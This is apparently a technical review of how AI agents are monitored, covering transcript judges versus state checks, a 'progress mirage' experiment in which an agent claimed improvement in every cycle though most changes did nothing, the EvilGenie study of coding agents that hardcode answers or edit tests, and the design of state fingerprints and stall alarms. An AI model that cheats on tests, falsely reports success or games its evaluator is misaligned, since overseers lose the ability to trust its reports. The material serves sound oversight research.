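A judge that has read the agent's transcript seems to check less of the work. When Setia and colleagues gave a judge both the transcript and access to the environment on 150 runs, it made an average of 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 when it had no transcript.

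The wording of a task may also influence a transcript judge. In a small test, Setia and colleagues added text to the task saying that the action was authorised, but kept the agent's command and its effect the same. The transcript judge caught 4 of 6 harms without the added text and 1 of 6 with it, while the state judge caught all six in both cases. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance.

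### The progress mirage

Park and Choi use the term *progress mirage* for a loop that records progress while the real outcome stagnates or gets worse. They had seen this on a consumer website where an agent worked for about six weeks and judged its own results. The agent accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. This was a single uncontrolled case, so they built an experiment to test whether the choice of evaluator matters.

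The agent's job was to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator measured four properties of the site: whether it had a clear call to action, the size of the page, the number of sign-up steps and the length of the text. It combined them into a weighted sum *z* and used a logistic function to turn this into the probability that a visitor signs up:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The simulator then counted how many of a fixed group of simulated visitors signed up. It used the same random numbers throughout a repetition, so the count could change only if the site changed.

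Park and Choi ran the agent and the simulator on separate, unconnected networks. The simulator could read the website's files, but the agent could not reach the sign-up records. Before each run, they confirmed that a trusted program could fetch a secret text from the simulator and that the agent could not, even with the exact address. They also searched the agent's output for the secret in every cycle and never found it. The sign-up count therefore met all three conditions of independence.

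In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live. The harness undid rejected changes and sent the agent the reason. Park and Choi compared three evaluators:

- **Self-report.** This evaluator accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why.
- **Strong judge.** A stronger model than the agent read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, to reject by default and to beware of decorative additions that make a page larger.
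- **Outside evaluator.** This one accepted a change only if the simulator's sign-up count rose. It told the agent the size of the change and the current count.

Each evaluator had three repetitions of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but 56% of them brought none, so its claims were useless for telling good changes from bad ones.

| | Self-report | Strong judge | Outside evaluator |
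|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that brought no gain | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Changes without gain that it accepted | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Real improvements that it rejected | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Average sign-ups at the highest point | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Average sign-ups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The site started at an average of 33.3 sign-ups, so it improved under all three evaluators. The agent found large improvements early, and the evaluators differed mainly in what they let it do afterwards.

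In one self-report run, the agent removed two sign-up steps, rewrote the landing page and removed a verification step, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. It then added praise from users, an email field and a named testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91. The evaluator recorded six improvements, but only three were real. The files changed in every cycle, so hashing them would not have revealed the problem either.

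The published rates imply that the strong judge accepted 4 of 10 changes that brought no gain and rejected 3 of 8 real improvements. It accepted a new banner with a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23. It also rejected rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups, because it judged that they had broken some links. Making this judge stricter might have prevented some of the bad changes, but at the risk of rejecting more good ones.

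Park and Choi then gave the agent a control task in which anyone could check success by reading the files. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text, and every evaluator received this list. The strong judge accepted no useless changes. Half of the changes the self-report evaluator accepted were useless, because it never checked the list. The judge's errors on the main task therefore don't reflect a general inability to evaluate websites.

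On the main task, the judge could read the whole website, including every property the simulator measured, but it lacked information on how much each property affected sign-ups. The experiment shows that one strong judge, with detailed instructions, could not reliably predict an outcome it had no way to measure. A judge with better information about how visitors behave might have made fewer errors, so the experiment does not show that every transcript judge must fail.

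The outside evaluator may also have helped by giving the agent the actual sign-up figures. Park and Choi ran three more repetitions in which the evaluator returned only its verdict. The final count averaged 110.0 (range 104 to 122), close to the 113.0 (range 92 to 130) with full feedback. The benefit seems to come mostly from blocking bad changes, though three repetitions are too few to rule out a smaller effect from the figures.

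### How far the result reaches

The experiment is a pilot with one agent model, one main task and three repetitions per evaluator. The order of the final averages may change in a larger test. One self-report run ended at 91 sign-ups, and the worst run under the outside evaluator ended at 92.

The outside evaluator had a 0% error rate by definition, because it accepted a change only when sign-ups rose, and an error meant accepting a change when they did not. For the same reason, its final count could never be lower than its highest count. The informative results are the error rates of the other two evaluators and the judge's success on the control task.

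Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error. They originally planned to count only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. By that definition, all three evaluators score 0% on the main task, because every bad change they accepted did harm. Counting harmful changes makes sense, and Park and Choi disclose the new definition, but the change is another reason to treat the result as exploratory.

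The size of the effect depends on the weights in the simulator. Park and Choi defend the general pattern by citing real online experiments, where by some reports about two thirds of ideas that experts find plausible fail to help. Real sign-ups are noisy and arrive late. An evaluator that accepts only immediate gains could reject good changes by chance, and it would always reject useful maintenance that leaves sign-ups unchanged.

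The sign-up count was also too narrow a goal. An independent signal protects the monitor from the agent's claims, but it can't correct a badly chosen measure. When the agent removed email verification, the simulator counted more sign-ups, and the outside evaluator's rule would reward the change. The strong judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. Park and Choi's scoring counts this rejection as an error, but many website owners would agree with the judge.

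### Why judges can do well on coding tasks

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that model judges were very good at detecting when coding agents cheat. The researchers gave agents 154 hard programming problems together with a file of test cases. An agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by changing the tests. A judge read the problem and the agent's final program, then decided whether the program was a genuine attempt.

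On the 145 problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. Hidden tests were independent of the agents, which never saw them, but they added little and were less informative than reading the program. In three cases, an agent's shortcut passed all the hidden tests without solving the problem in general.

The two judges had to answer different questions, so this result need not conflict with Park and Choi's. The text of a program that returns memorised answers contains evidence of cheating, but a website's files don't show how many people will sign up. Gabor and colleagues' judge also read the program rather than the agent's description of it, so it was inspecting part of the environment. A monitor can likewise learn a lot from a coding agent's files, but for an agent that is supposed to attract customers,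 it needs the sign-up records.

The coding result rests on only about a dozen instances of cheating, and the published rates imply that about four of these were on the clearly specified problems. People reviewed the programs that an automatic check had flagged and only a sample of the rest, so some cheating may have gone unnoticed. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to find larger codebases harder.

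GPT-5, the judge, missed two cases of cheating on a problem with an incorrect test case. The agents had written programs to match the wrong answer. The judge did not have the test file, so the programs may have looked like honest mistakes.

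## How the state of an environment is fingerprinted

If one digit of an on-screen clock changes, a hash of the screen changes completely. A monitor that hashed everything visible would keep recording changes even when the agent had achieved nothing. Most of the work in building a fingerprint is deciding what to include before hashing.

### From a state to a fingerprint

Building a fingerprint takes six steps:

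1. Choose which part of the environment counts. For a coding agent, this might be the project's files but not the rest of the disk.
2. Read that part once the last action has had time to take effect.
3. Put the contents in a standard order, because many programs return the same items in a different order each time.
4. Remove whatever changes by itself, such as clocks, blinking cursors, advertisements and session identifiers (codes that a website issues to recognise a visitor).
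5. Hash the result.
6. Store the hash with the step number.

Let *s*ₜ be the state after step *t*, *r* the function that reads the chosen part, *c* the clean-up in steps 3 and 4, and *h* the hash. The fingerprint is then

*F*ₜ = *h*(*c*(*r*(*s*ₜ))).

In the second step, if the monitor reads a page before it has finished loading, it captures the old page and records a successful click as one that did nothing. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, mapped the screens of ten phone apps and waited two seconds before each reading, or longer for screens that load slowly, such as a book opening in a reading app.

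Keeping the original reading with the hash helps people investigate alarms, because the state can't be recovered from its hash. From the hashes alone, they could tell that something had changed but not what. Zhang, Liang and colleagues saved the screenshot, a description of the screen's structure and the time with every pair of hashes.

Suppose the greyed-out update switch from the first section is on a web page, and the agent clicks it between two readings. The fingerprints in this table are invented:

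| Part of the page | Before the click | After the click | What the monitor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | /updates?session=91af | /updates?session=d07c | /updates |
| Clock | 14:03 | 14:04 | Nothing |
| Advertisement | Printer ink | Antivirus software | Nothing |
| Heading | Automatic updates | Automatic updates | All of it |
| Switch | Off, disabled | Off, disabled | All of it |
| **Fingerprint of the whole page** | 3fa2 | b81d | |
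| **Fingerprint of the parts kept** | 52c9 | 52c9 | |

The first fingerprint suggests that the click worked. The second correctly shows no change.

### Too fine and too coarse

A fingerprint is *too fine* if it changes when nothing relevant to the task has changed. The whole-page fingerprint above has this fault and would hide a stall. A fingerprint is *too coarse* if it stays the same when something relevant has changed, which can cause a false alarm while the agent is making progress.

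Removing more of the state makes a fingerprint coarser. For example, deleting every number from a page to remove the clock would also delete the total in a shopping basket, so the agent could keep adding items without changing the fingerprint. In the extreme case, a detector hashes a constant and treats every state as the same, as one real stall detector did.

Which changes are relevant depends on the task. Prices that change on their own are noise when an agent is correcting a delivery address, but the fingerprint has to include prices when the agent's task is to update them. A fingerprint that works well for one agent may therefore be useless for another on the same website.

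### How many bits a fingerprint needs

Two different states can also get the same fingerprint by accident, which is called a *collision*. A fingerprint of *b* bits has 2^*b* possible values. If the hash function spreads states evenly over them, any two different states collide with probability 1/2^*b*. Among *n* different states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

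*n*(*n* − 1)/2 ÷ 2^*b*.

The four-character fingerprints in the example have 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. A run with 100 different states contains 4,950 pairs of states, so the expected number of collisions is 4,950 ÷ 65,536, or about 0.076. Roughly one such run in fourteen would contain a collision.

| Different states | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.000001 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
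| 1,000 | 7.6 | 0.0001 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100,000 | 76,000 | 1.2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

These figures apply to a monitor that compares every state with every earlier one, which is necessary to detect a loop with several stages. A monitor that compares each state only with the previous one makes 99 comparisons in a run of 100 states, so the expected number of collisions is only 0.0015, even with 16-bit fingerprints.

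With 64 bits, accidental collisions are negligible in either case, and the extra storage is trivial. But extra bits don't help if the fingerprint is too coarse. If the clean-up removes the only difference between two states, the hash function receives the same data for both and returns the same value.

### Code repositories and databases

A code repository is one of the easier environments to fingerprint, because files rarely change by themselves. The monitor hashes the contents of each file. For each folder, it then lists the names and hashes of the items inside, sorts the list by name and hashes the result. Repeating this up to the top folder gives one hash for the whole tree.

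Take a project with a file called README and a folder called src, which contains app.py and test.py:

*H*(src) = *h*(app.py, *H*(app.py), test.py, *H*(test.py))

*H*(project) = *h*(README, *H*(README), src, *H*(src))

If the agent edits one character of app.py, the hashes of app.py, src and the project change, while those of README and test.py stay the same. The monitor can find the edited file by following the changed hashes down from the project's hash.

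Git, the most widely used version-control program, already stores projects this way. Its tree hash covers file names, contents and whether a file is executable, but not the time of the last edit, so saving a file again without changes doesn't change the hash. But Git builds the tree only from files that somebody has added to its index, a list of what will go into the next saved version. If an agent writes a new file and doesn't add it, the tree hash stays the same. A monitor can avoid this by adding all the files to a separate index or by reading the folders directly.

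The monitor should normally skip caches, logs and Git's own folder, which can change when the agent merely runs a command. It should also skip compiled programs if the task is to fix a bug in the source code, but not if the task is to get the program to compile, since the compiled program is then the result.

To fingerprint a database, the monitor first selects the tables and columns that matter. For the airline agent that falsely confirmed a $686 refund, these would be reservations and payments. A table's rows have no fixed order, so the monitor sorts them by a column that identifies each row, such as the reservation number. It must also write values in a consistent format, so that 686 and 686.00 do not count as different amounts.

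Many tables have a column that records when each row was last saved. If an agent saves the same reservation ten times without changing it, only this column changes. Leaving the column out of the fingerprint keeps the fingerprint the same after each save, which reveals the loop. The monitor should also read all the tables within a single transaction, so that all the data comes from the same moment. Otherwise it might read the reservations before a change and the payments after it, and fingerprint a state that never existed.

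Sorting a very large table after every step is slow. The monitor can instead hash each row separately and add up the hashes, keeping only the last 64 bits of the sum. The order of the rows doesn't affect the sum, and when one row changes, the monitor can subtract the old hash and add the new one. A similar method combines the hashes with exclusive or (XOR), which compares them bit by bit. It is less safe because two identical rows cancel out. If an agent entered the same payment twice by mistake, the fingerprint would return to its value before the first entry.

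### Web pages

A web page has an address, a structure and visible text. The structure is a tree of elements, such as headings, buttons and form fields, which the browser builds from the page's code. The address alone is too coarse a fingerprint, because many modern sites change the whole page without changing the address. The structure alone can also miss many differences, since two different bookings may have the same layout.

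*stateFingerprint.js*, a module from a program that explores websites automatically, combines all three. It also lists open components, such as pop-up windows and menus, and records whether the page is loading or showing an error. It replaces values in the visible text that change by themselves with standard ones. It also replaces numbers in the address with a placeholder, so /orders/1042 and /orders/1043 both become /orders/:id.

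The placeholder makes sense for exploration, because a program learning how a site works gains little from visiting ten thousand order pages. But the placeholder removes a sign of progress when an agent has to process those orders one by one. The visible text may still show which order is open, unless the clean-up removes the numbers there too.

ras-agent, a software package for running agents, uses a much simpler page fingerprint. It calculates a SHA-256 hash, which has 256 bits, from four inputs: the full address, the page title, the number of clickable elements and the number of characters of text. Suppose an agent is correcting the delivery date on an order:

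| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Address | /orders/1042 | /orders/1042 |
| Title | Order 1042 | Order 1042 |
| Clickable elements | 14 | 14 |
| Characters of text | 612 | 612 |
| Delivery date (not an input) | 12 May | 19 May |

The order has changed as the task required, but the fingerprint has not, because all four inputs are the same. An agent that corrected several dates on one page would look stalled throughout. The count changes when a label goes from "Off" to "On", but only because "On" is shorter. It would stay the same if a switch showed its position by colour alone.

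The same fingerprint can also be too sensitive. If a line on the page changes from "updated 9 minutes ago" to "updated 10 minutes ago", the text grows by one character and the fingerprint changes. A new session identifier in the address also changes it. An agent stuck on such a page would appear to be making changes.

Counts are quick to compute, and they catch the common case of an agent clicking an unresponsive button on a page where nothing else is changing. Hashing the cleaned-up text instead of counting its characters would fix the delivery-date example with little extra computation.

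zeptoclaw, a small personal assistant that can operate a phone, keeps more detail. It makes a short text key for each element on the screen, sorts the keys and joins them into one long string. Sorting prevents a false change when the phone lists the same elements in a different order. The code calls the result a hash, but it is the full string, so it takes up more space and cannot suffer accidental collisions. It can still be too coarse if the keys leave something out. The program records whether each element is enabled and whether it is ticked, for example, and a changed switch will alter the fingerprint only if its key includes that information or some other detail that changes with it.

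### When one step contains many actions

Step-by-step fingerprints also depend on how the harness defines a step. In older versions of browser-use, an open-source project that lets a model operate a web browser, the agent could request several actions in a single step, four by default, for example to fill in four form fields. According to Browser Use's *All Parameters*, the harness carried out the actions only until the page changed. It therefore looked for changes within a step as well as between steps.

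In version 1.0, released in November 2026, the Browser Use agent instead writes Python code and runs it in a session that stays open for the whole run (Zunic, 2026, *browser-use 1.0.8*). A step is now one request to the model, in which the agent writes one piece of code, runs it and reads the output. That code might open a page, click a button and run a script on the page.

A fingerprint taken after each step shows only where the code left the browser. If the code opens twenty product pages, copies their prices and returns to the first page, the fingerprint will be the same as before. The prices may now be in the Python session's memory or in a file, and a monitor that fingerprints only the page will miss them. A monitor for this kind of agent could also fingerprint the agent's working folder, or fingerprint the page whenever the code sends a command to the browser.

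The harness can also add its own changes. Browser Use displays orange brackets for one second around whatever its agent clicks or types into, so that people can follow along. It keeps the brackets out of the agent's screenshots and the page's text, but a separate monitor that captures the visible browser window could record them, and every useless click would then seem to change the screen.

### Three ways to compare screenshots

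Some environments can be observed only through screenshots. A monitoring program can compare them using exact hashes, perceptual hashes or learned image embeddings.

An exact hash treats two screenshots as the same only if every pixel matches. The monitor should hash the pixels rather than the image file, because the same picture can be saved as two different files. It also needs to black out the clock, the mouse pointer and any area with video or advertisements before hashing. This works well if those areas stay in one place, but a notification that pops up elsewhere will still change the hash.

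A *perceptual hash* gives similar values to pictures that look alike. One common version shrinks the screenshot to a grid of grey cells, nine across and eight down. In each row, it compares every cell with its neighbour on the right and records a 1 if the left cell is brighter and a 0 otherwise. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits. The monitor then counts the bits that differ between two hashes, which is called the *Hamming distance*. If the distance is below a threshold, it treats the screenshots as the same state.

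Shrinking a screenshot removes trivial changes such as a blinking cursor, but it can also remove important ones. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, each grid cell covers about 28,800 pixels. A switch of 40 by 20 pixels fills less than 3% of a cell, so turning it on may not change any bit of the fingerprint.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, in such a way that pictures with similar content get similar lists. CLIP, a widely used network, learned this by matching pictures with captions. Monitors usually compare two embeddings *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity,

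cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Embeddings can recognise a page after its layout has shifted, which may defeat a perceptual hash. But two copies of a form, one empty and one filled in, may be nearly identical to the network.

| Method | Treats two screenshots as the same if | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
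| Exact hash | Every pixel it covers matches | Too fine: a notification counts as a change |
| Perceptual hash | Their patterns of light and dark are close | Too coarse: a small switch goes unnoticed |
| Image embedding | Their content is similar, as the network measures it | Too coarse: a form looks the same before and after the agent fills it in |

The last two methods need a threshold, such as the similarity above which Kumar and colleagues merge screens in *CURA*. With a threshold, screenshot A can match B and B can match C without A matching C, which can't happen with exact hashes. If a progress bar advances by 2% at each step, every screenshot may be close enough to the previous one to count as unchanged, even though the bar eventually fills. Comparing each new screenshot with the first one in the unchanged stretch solves this, because the differences then add up.

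### GraceBench: a picture and a structure

Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined two exact hashes in GraceBench, a benchmark that examines whether and how phone agents reach their goal. They first mapped each app, with its screens as points and the actions that lead between them as arrows. An AI agent explored the apps to collect the screens, and the researchers reviewed the maps by hand.

Each screen received two 64-bit hashes. The first covers the screenshot. The second covers the screen's structure, and its inputs are:

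- the name of the Activity, which is Android's term for one screen of an app
- the number of elements on the screen
- the number of clickable elements
- the first 18 controls that the program considers stable

To find stable controls, the program drops any whose text contains a username, price, popularity count, long number or other changeable value. It also rounds positions to eight-pixel cells when it removes duplicates, so that a button that shifts slightly is not counted twice.

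The two hashes tend to fail in opposite directions. The clock at the top of a phone is enough to change a screenshot hash, while the structure hash ignores the clock but can also miss a new price. A stall monitor could read the pair as follows, though GraceBench itself uses the hashes only to build its maps:

| Screenshot hash | Structure hash | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Nothing visible changed |
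| Changed | Same | A clock, an animation, or new content in the same layout |
| Same | Changed | Something changed in the app's list of elements but not in the picture |
| Changed | Changed | A different screen, or new elements on the same one |

The second row is the difficult one because it includes both a ticking clock and a corrected price. The structure hash can also be too fine-grained, since an advertisement that loads late may add elements.

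Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined hashes with other evidence to judge whether two screens were the same. The exploring agent gave each screen a descriptive name. If several stored screens had that name, the program scored each as a possible match, adding 160 points for an identical screenshot hash, 120 for an identical structure hash and 100 for the same Activity, and subtracting 40 for a different Activity. Before merging two screens, it also checked pop-up windows, the selected tab, the scroll position and the purpose of the screen. Merging reduced 3,265 recorded screens to 2,909 states, so about 11% were duplicates.

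The researchers then ran eleven models on 169 tasks, with two versions of the instructions for each task and at most 15 actions per run. To place each step on the map, they used AI evaluators that looked at video of the run, not the hashes. Human experts checked a sample of 3,487 steps without seeing the evaluators' labels. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

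where *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the two sides agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa was 0.80 for whether a step matched the expected states on the map and 0.87 for whether it belonged to a loop. The evaluators also had a label for steps that caused no meaningful change, but the published audit has no separate figure for it. None of these figures shows how accurate the hashes would be as a stall detector.

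The maps show that 51% of the 1,294 successful runs contained at least one loop or departure from the route, which a final score would not show. Loops occurred in about 65% of failed runs, but also in 21% of successful runs with detailed instructions and 27% of those with short ones. In 126 successful runs, the agent never left the route but still looped at least once.

### GUITAR: grouping screens by their role

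*GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats two screens as the same state if they play the same role in a task, regardless of how they look. Two product pages with different layouts are one state if the agent can buy the item on either. In a map app, the page for entering a journey and the page showing the route look similar but are separate states, because the agent has to do different things on them.

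The definition has the form

φ(*x*, *a*, *g*) → *s*,

where *x* is the screen, *a* the action the agent takes there, *g* the goal and *s* the resulting state. A model that can read both pictures and text does the grouping. It writes a caption for every screenshot, turns each successful run into a chain of states, and merges the chains into one graph. It then rewrites the chains with the graph's names for the states and assigns every screenshot to one of them.

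Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared this with two similarity-based methods, using recorded runs from three phone apps and three websites. One method merged a screenshot into an existing state if its perceptual hash was within a Hamming distance of 25, or if the description of the action was similar enough. If the hash had the common length of 64 bits, this threshold is loose, since about 3% of random pairs would pass it. The other method, PageAgent, asked a model which screens were alike.

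The researchers scored the results by measuring how similar the actions on the same arrow of the graph were to each other, then subtracting the similarity between actions on different arrows. A higher score means the states separate different kinds of behaviour better.

| Method | Average number of states | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual hash and action text | 14 | 10 |
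| PageAgent | 30 | 11 |
| GUITAR | 11 | 24 |

GUITAR has a large average lead, but it came from the three apps and one of the websites. On each of the other two sites, one of the similarity methods had a slightly larger gap than GUITAR. The score also favours GUITAR somewhat, because GUITAR uses the agent's next action to assign a screen to a state, and the score measures how well the states sort actions. The perceptual-hash method also used action descriptions, but not the goal or the earlier steps.

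The comparison shows that screens can have similar roles without looking similar. In the map app, only 41% of the screenshot pairs that GUITAR put in the same state had a CLIP similarity above 70%. A monitor that used this threshold would have treated most of these pairs as different states.

Grouping by role is also hard to automate. When people checked GUITAR's assignments, they corrected none in the CNN news app and 5% in a recipe app, but 25% in the map app and 21% to 24% on the websites. The researchers attribute the higher rates to richer changing content and more varied layouts.

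GUITAR is meant to find the screens where agents often fail. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues deliberately corrupted 10% of its state labels, merging some states that should be separate and splitting others, the ranking of states by number of failures hardly changed, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 on the two sets of tasks. Across eight agents, the worst fifth of the states accounted for 60% of failures. Giving agents extra guidance in those states raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 percentage points, or by 1.9 on runs the researchers had not used to build the graph.

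A stall monitor has to judge one run while it is happening, so it can't average its errors over many runs in this way. A single wrong merge can make two different screens look like a repeat. GUITAR also builds its graph in advance from recorded runs, so the graph may lack rare screens or screens the app's developers added later.

Even correct roles are too coarse to be the only fingerprint. Zhang, Bai and colleagues give a simple example of a task whose states run A → A → B → C, where the repeated A stands for several actions on the same kind of screen. An agent correctly filling in a long form might stay in A for ten steps.

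The role could still be useful alongside a finer fingerprint. An agent that searches menu after menu for a way around the greyed-out switch produces a new screenshot at every step, so an exact hash would keep changing. If all those screens had the same role, the monitor could detect that the agent was still at the same point in the task.

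## Rules that turn fingerprints into an alarm

A monitor that takes a fingerprint after every step builds a list of values, *F*₀, *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on, where *F*₀ describes the environment before the agent's first action. It needs a rule for deciding when the list indicates a stall. The simplest rules only check whether two fingerprints are equal.

### Five rules

A monitor could raise an alarm in any of these cases:

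1. The last *n* steps have all left the state unchanged, so *F*ₜ = *F*ₜ₋₁ = … = *F*ₜ₋ₙ.
2. The state alternates between two values, so *F*ₜ = *F*ₜ₋₂ and *F*ₜ₋₁ = *F*ₜ₋₃, but *F*ₜ ≠ *F*ₜ₋₁.
3. The current state has occurred *m* times since the run began.
4. None of the last *w* steps has produced a state that is new to the run.
5. The agent claims to have finished at step *T*, but there is no net change, so *F*_T = *F*₀.

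Suppose an agent again has to turn on automatic updates, but this time clicking the switch opens a message saying that only an administrator can change the setting. Let A be the empty desktop, B the settings window, C the update panel, and D the panel with the message in front of it. The limits are three unchanged steps, three occurrences of a state, and five steps without a new state.

| Step | Action | Fingerprint | Unchanged steps in a row | Times this state has occurred | Steps since a new state |
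|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Click beside the settings icon | A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Open the settings | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Open the update panel | C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Click beside the switch | C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Click the switch | D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Close the message | C | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | Click the switch | D | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | Close the message | C | 0 | 4 | 3 |
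| 9 | Click the switch | D | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | Click the panel behind the message | D | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 11 | Click the panel again | D | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 12 | Click the panel again | D | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The visit count raises the first alarm, at step 6, when C occurs for the third time. The alternation rule follows at step 7, after the agent has alternated C, D, C, D. The no-new-state rule raises its alarm at step 10, because the agent first reached D at step 5. The unchanged-steps rule comes last, at step 12, because the agent kept opening and closing the message until step 9, and each of those steps changed the screen.

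This order depends on the limits and on what counts as a visit. If the visit count allowed one more occurrence, it would raise its alarm at step 8, after the alternation rule. The table counts step 4 as a visit, although the agent was already in C and its click did nothing. If only arrivals count, the agent reaches C for the third time at step 8.

An unchanged-steps rule misses every loop with more than one stage, and an alternation rule misses loops with three or more. A visit count catches loops of any length, but it also flags healthy work that keeps returning to the same state. For example, an agent that handles orders one at a time may return to an identical list after each order. The no-new-state rule does not flag this agent, because each order page is new and resets the count. However, it misses an agent that wanders from menu to menu, because each new menu also resets the count.

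The net-change rule runs only once, when the agent says it has finished. It would not have helped in the example, because if the agent had claimed success at step 12, the monitor would have compared A with D and found a difference, although updates were still off. If the fingerprint had covered only the stored update setting, it would have been the same both times, and the rule would have caught the false success. The rule also makes sense only for tasks that require a change, unlike looking up a phone number, which should leave everything as it was.

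How much the net-change rule can catch depends on the agent. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that agents solve by editing code. The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, ended 28% of its runs without editing any file when the harness made it keep a written plan, and 69% when the harness didn't. For the two strongest models, the share was at most 2.4% with or without the plan requirement, so the rule would have caught almost nothing. The paper doesn't report how many of the runs without an edit ended in a claim of success.

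The unchanged-steps rule compares each state with the previous one, while the net-change rule compares the last state with the first. Confusing the two can disable an alarm. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a harness with a limit on consecutive attempts that change nothing. The harness had six copies of its change detector, and all six compared the files with a snapshot taken at the start of the loop and never refreshed. Once any attempt had written to a file, the detector registered a change on every later attempt, even those that changed nothing.

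### What chess players count

Chess has separate rules for repetition and for lack of progress. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move.

Under the chess repetition rule, two positions are the same only if the pieces stand on the same squares, the same player is about to move, and both players have the same special moves available, such as castling. Two boards that look identical can therefore count as different positions. Anyone designing a monitor must similarly decide what to include in a fingerprint.

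The fifty-move rule can end a chess game in which no position has recurred. It works because pawns never move backwards and captured pieces never return, so a game can contain only a limited number of pawn moves and captures.

The no-new-state rule resembles the fifty-move rule in chess, because both count the steps since a certain kind of event. But a new state is a much weaker sign of progress than a capture, since an agent can reset the count by opening another menu. To copy the fifty-move rule, a monitor needs a list of events that count as progress in the task, such as a test that passes for the first time or an order marked as shipped.

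*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) applies a simple version of this idea to coding agents. Its detector reacts when an agent rereads material without making an edit, or repeats a command and gets the same failure. An edit may be useless, but a coding agent can't fix anything without making one.

When each attempt receives a score, the natural event to monitor is a new best score. *ROAR* (2026) examined AI research systems that repeatedly try to improve a solution. After *k* attempts without a new best, it checked whether one appeared within the next *k*/3 attempts. This usually happened less than 15% of the time, and only about 4% after the longest runs without a new best. On one task, optimising a program for graphics chips, the rate reached 40% after 30 or more attempts, but the results varied too much to support a conclusion.

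*ROAR* compares these rates with 63%. If *k* attempts in a row fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably no higher than about 3/*k*. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in the next *k*/3 attempts would be about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Because this is an upper limit, lower rates are not surprising in themselves. They still suggest that it is reasonable to raise an alarm after a long run of failures, although the follow-up period was short and some systems may already have been close to the best possible score.

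The fifty-move rule also turns some wins into draws. Computer analysis has found endgames that one side can win only by making more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Similarly, a fixed limit can stop an agent that is slow but still making progress.

### Counting repeated actions

Many harnesses count the agent's actions instead of fingerprinting the environment. This is easier because the harness already records every tool call and does not need to read a disk or a screen.

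Fan and colleagues' harness looks for consecutive calls to the same tool with byte-identical arguments. After five such calls, it inserts a reminder telling the agent to move on. If the calls are all failing, it ends the run after eight. Any difference in the arguments resets the count, so an agent can read a long file page by page without triggering an alarm, but it can also avoid detection by adding a space to a repeated command. Fan and colleagues used the same detector in every setting they compared, so their results don't show how much it helped.

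*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that hashes each tool call's name and arguments and keeps the last 20 hashes. It catches a loop within three repetitions, even if the repeated calls are not consecutive. It replaced cruder checks, such as one that counted consecutive file reads even when the agent was reading different files.

A window of this kind needs a sensible minimum number of repeats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) formally defines a loop as two equal action hashes at steps *i* and *j* with *j* − *i* ≤ *W*, where *W* is the window size. A single repeat meets this definition, so an agent that runs the tests, fixes a bug and runs the tests again would count as looping.

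Actions and states give different information:

| | State stays the same | State changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Same action** | Clicking a greyed-out switch: both kinds of rule raise an alarm | Pressing "next page": only the action rule raises an alarm, and it is false |
| **Different action** | Trying the mouse, the keyboard and a shortcut on a dead switch: only the state rule raises an alarm | Healthy work, or aimless wandering: neither rule raises an alarm |

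The top right-hand case happens in practice. *How to disable loop detection?*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, describes an agent playing a browser game by pressing arrow keys and taking a screenshot after each move to see the result. Cursor's detector treated this as a loop. A reply called the behaviour valid but explained that users could not switch the detector off.

The same weakness affects published loop rates. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted a run as repetitive if the agent made the same call three or more times in a row, whether or not the result was the same. By this measure, 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's were repetitive. The study's example is an agent that submitted "HEAD NORTH" three times, but three such commands might lead through three different places.

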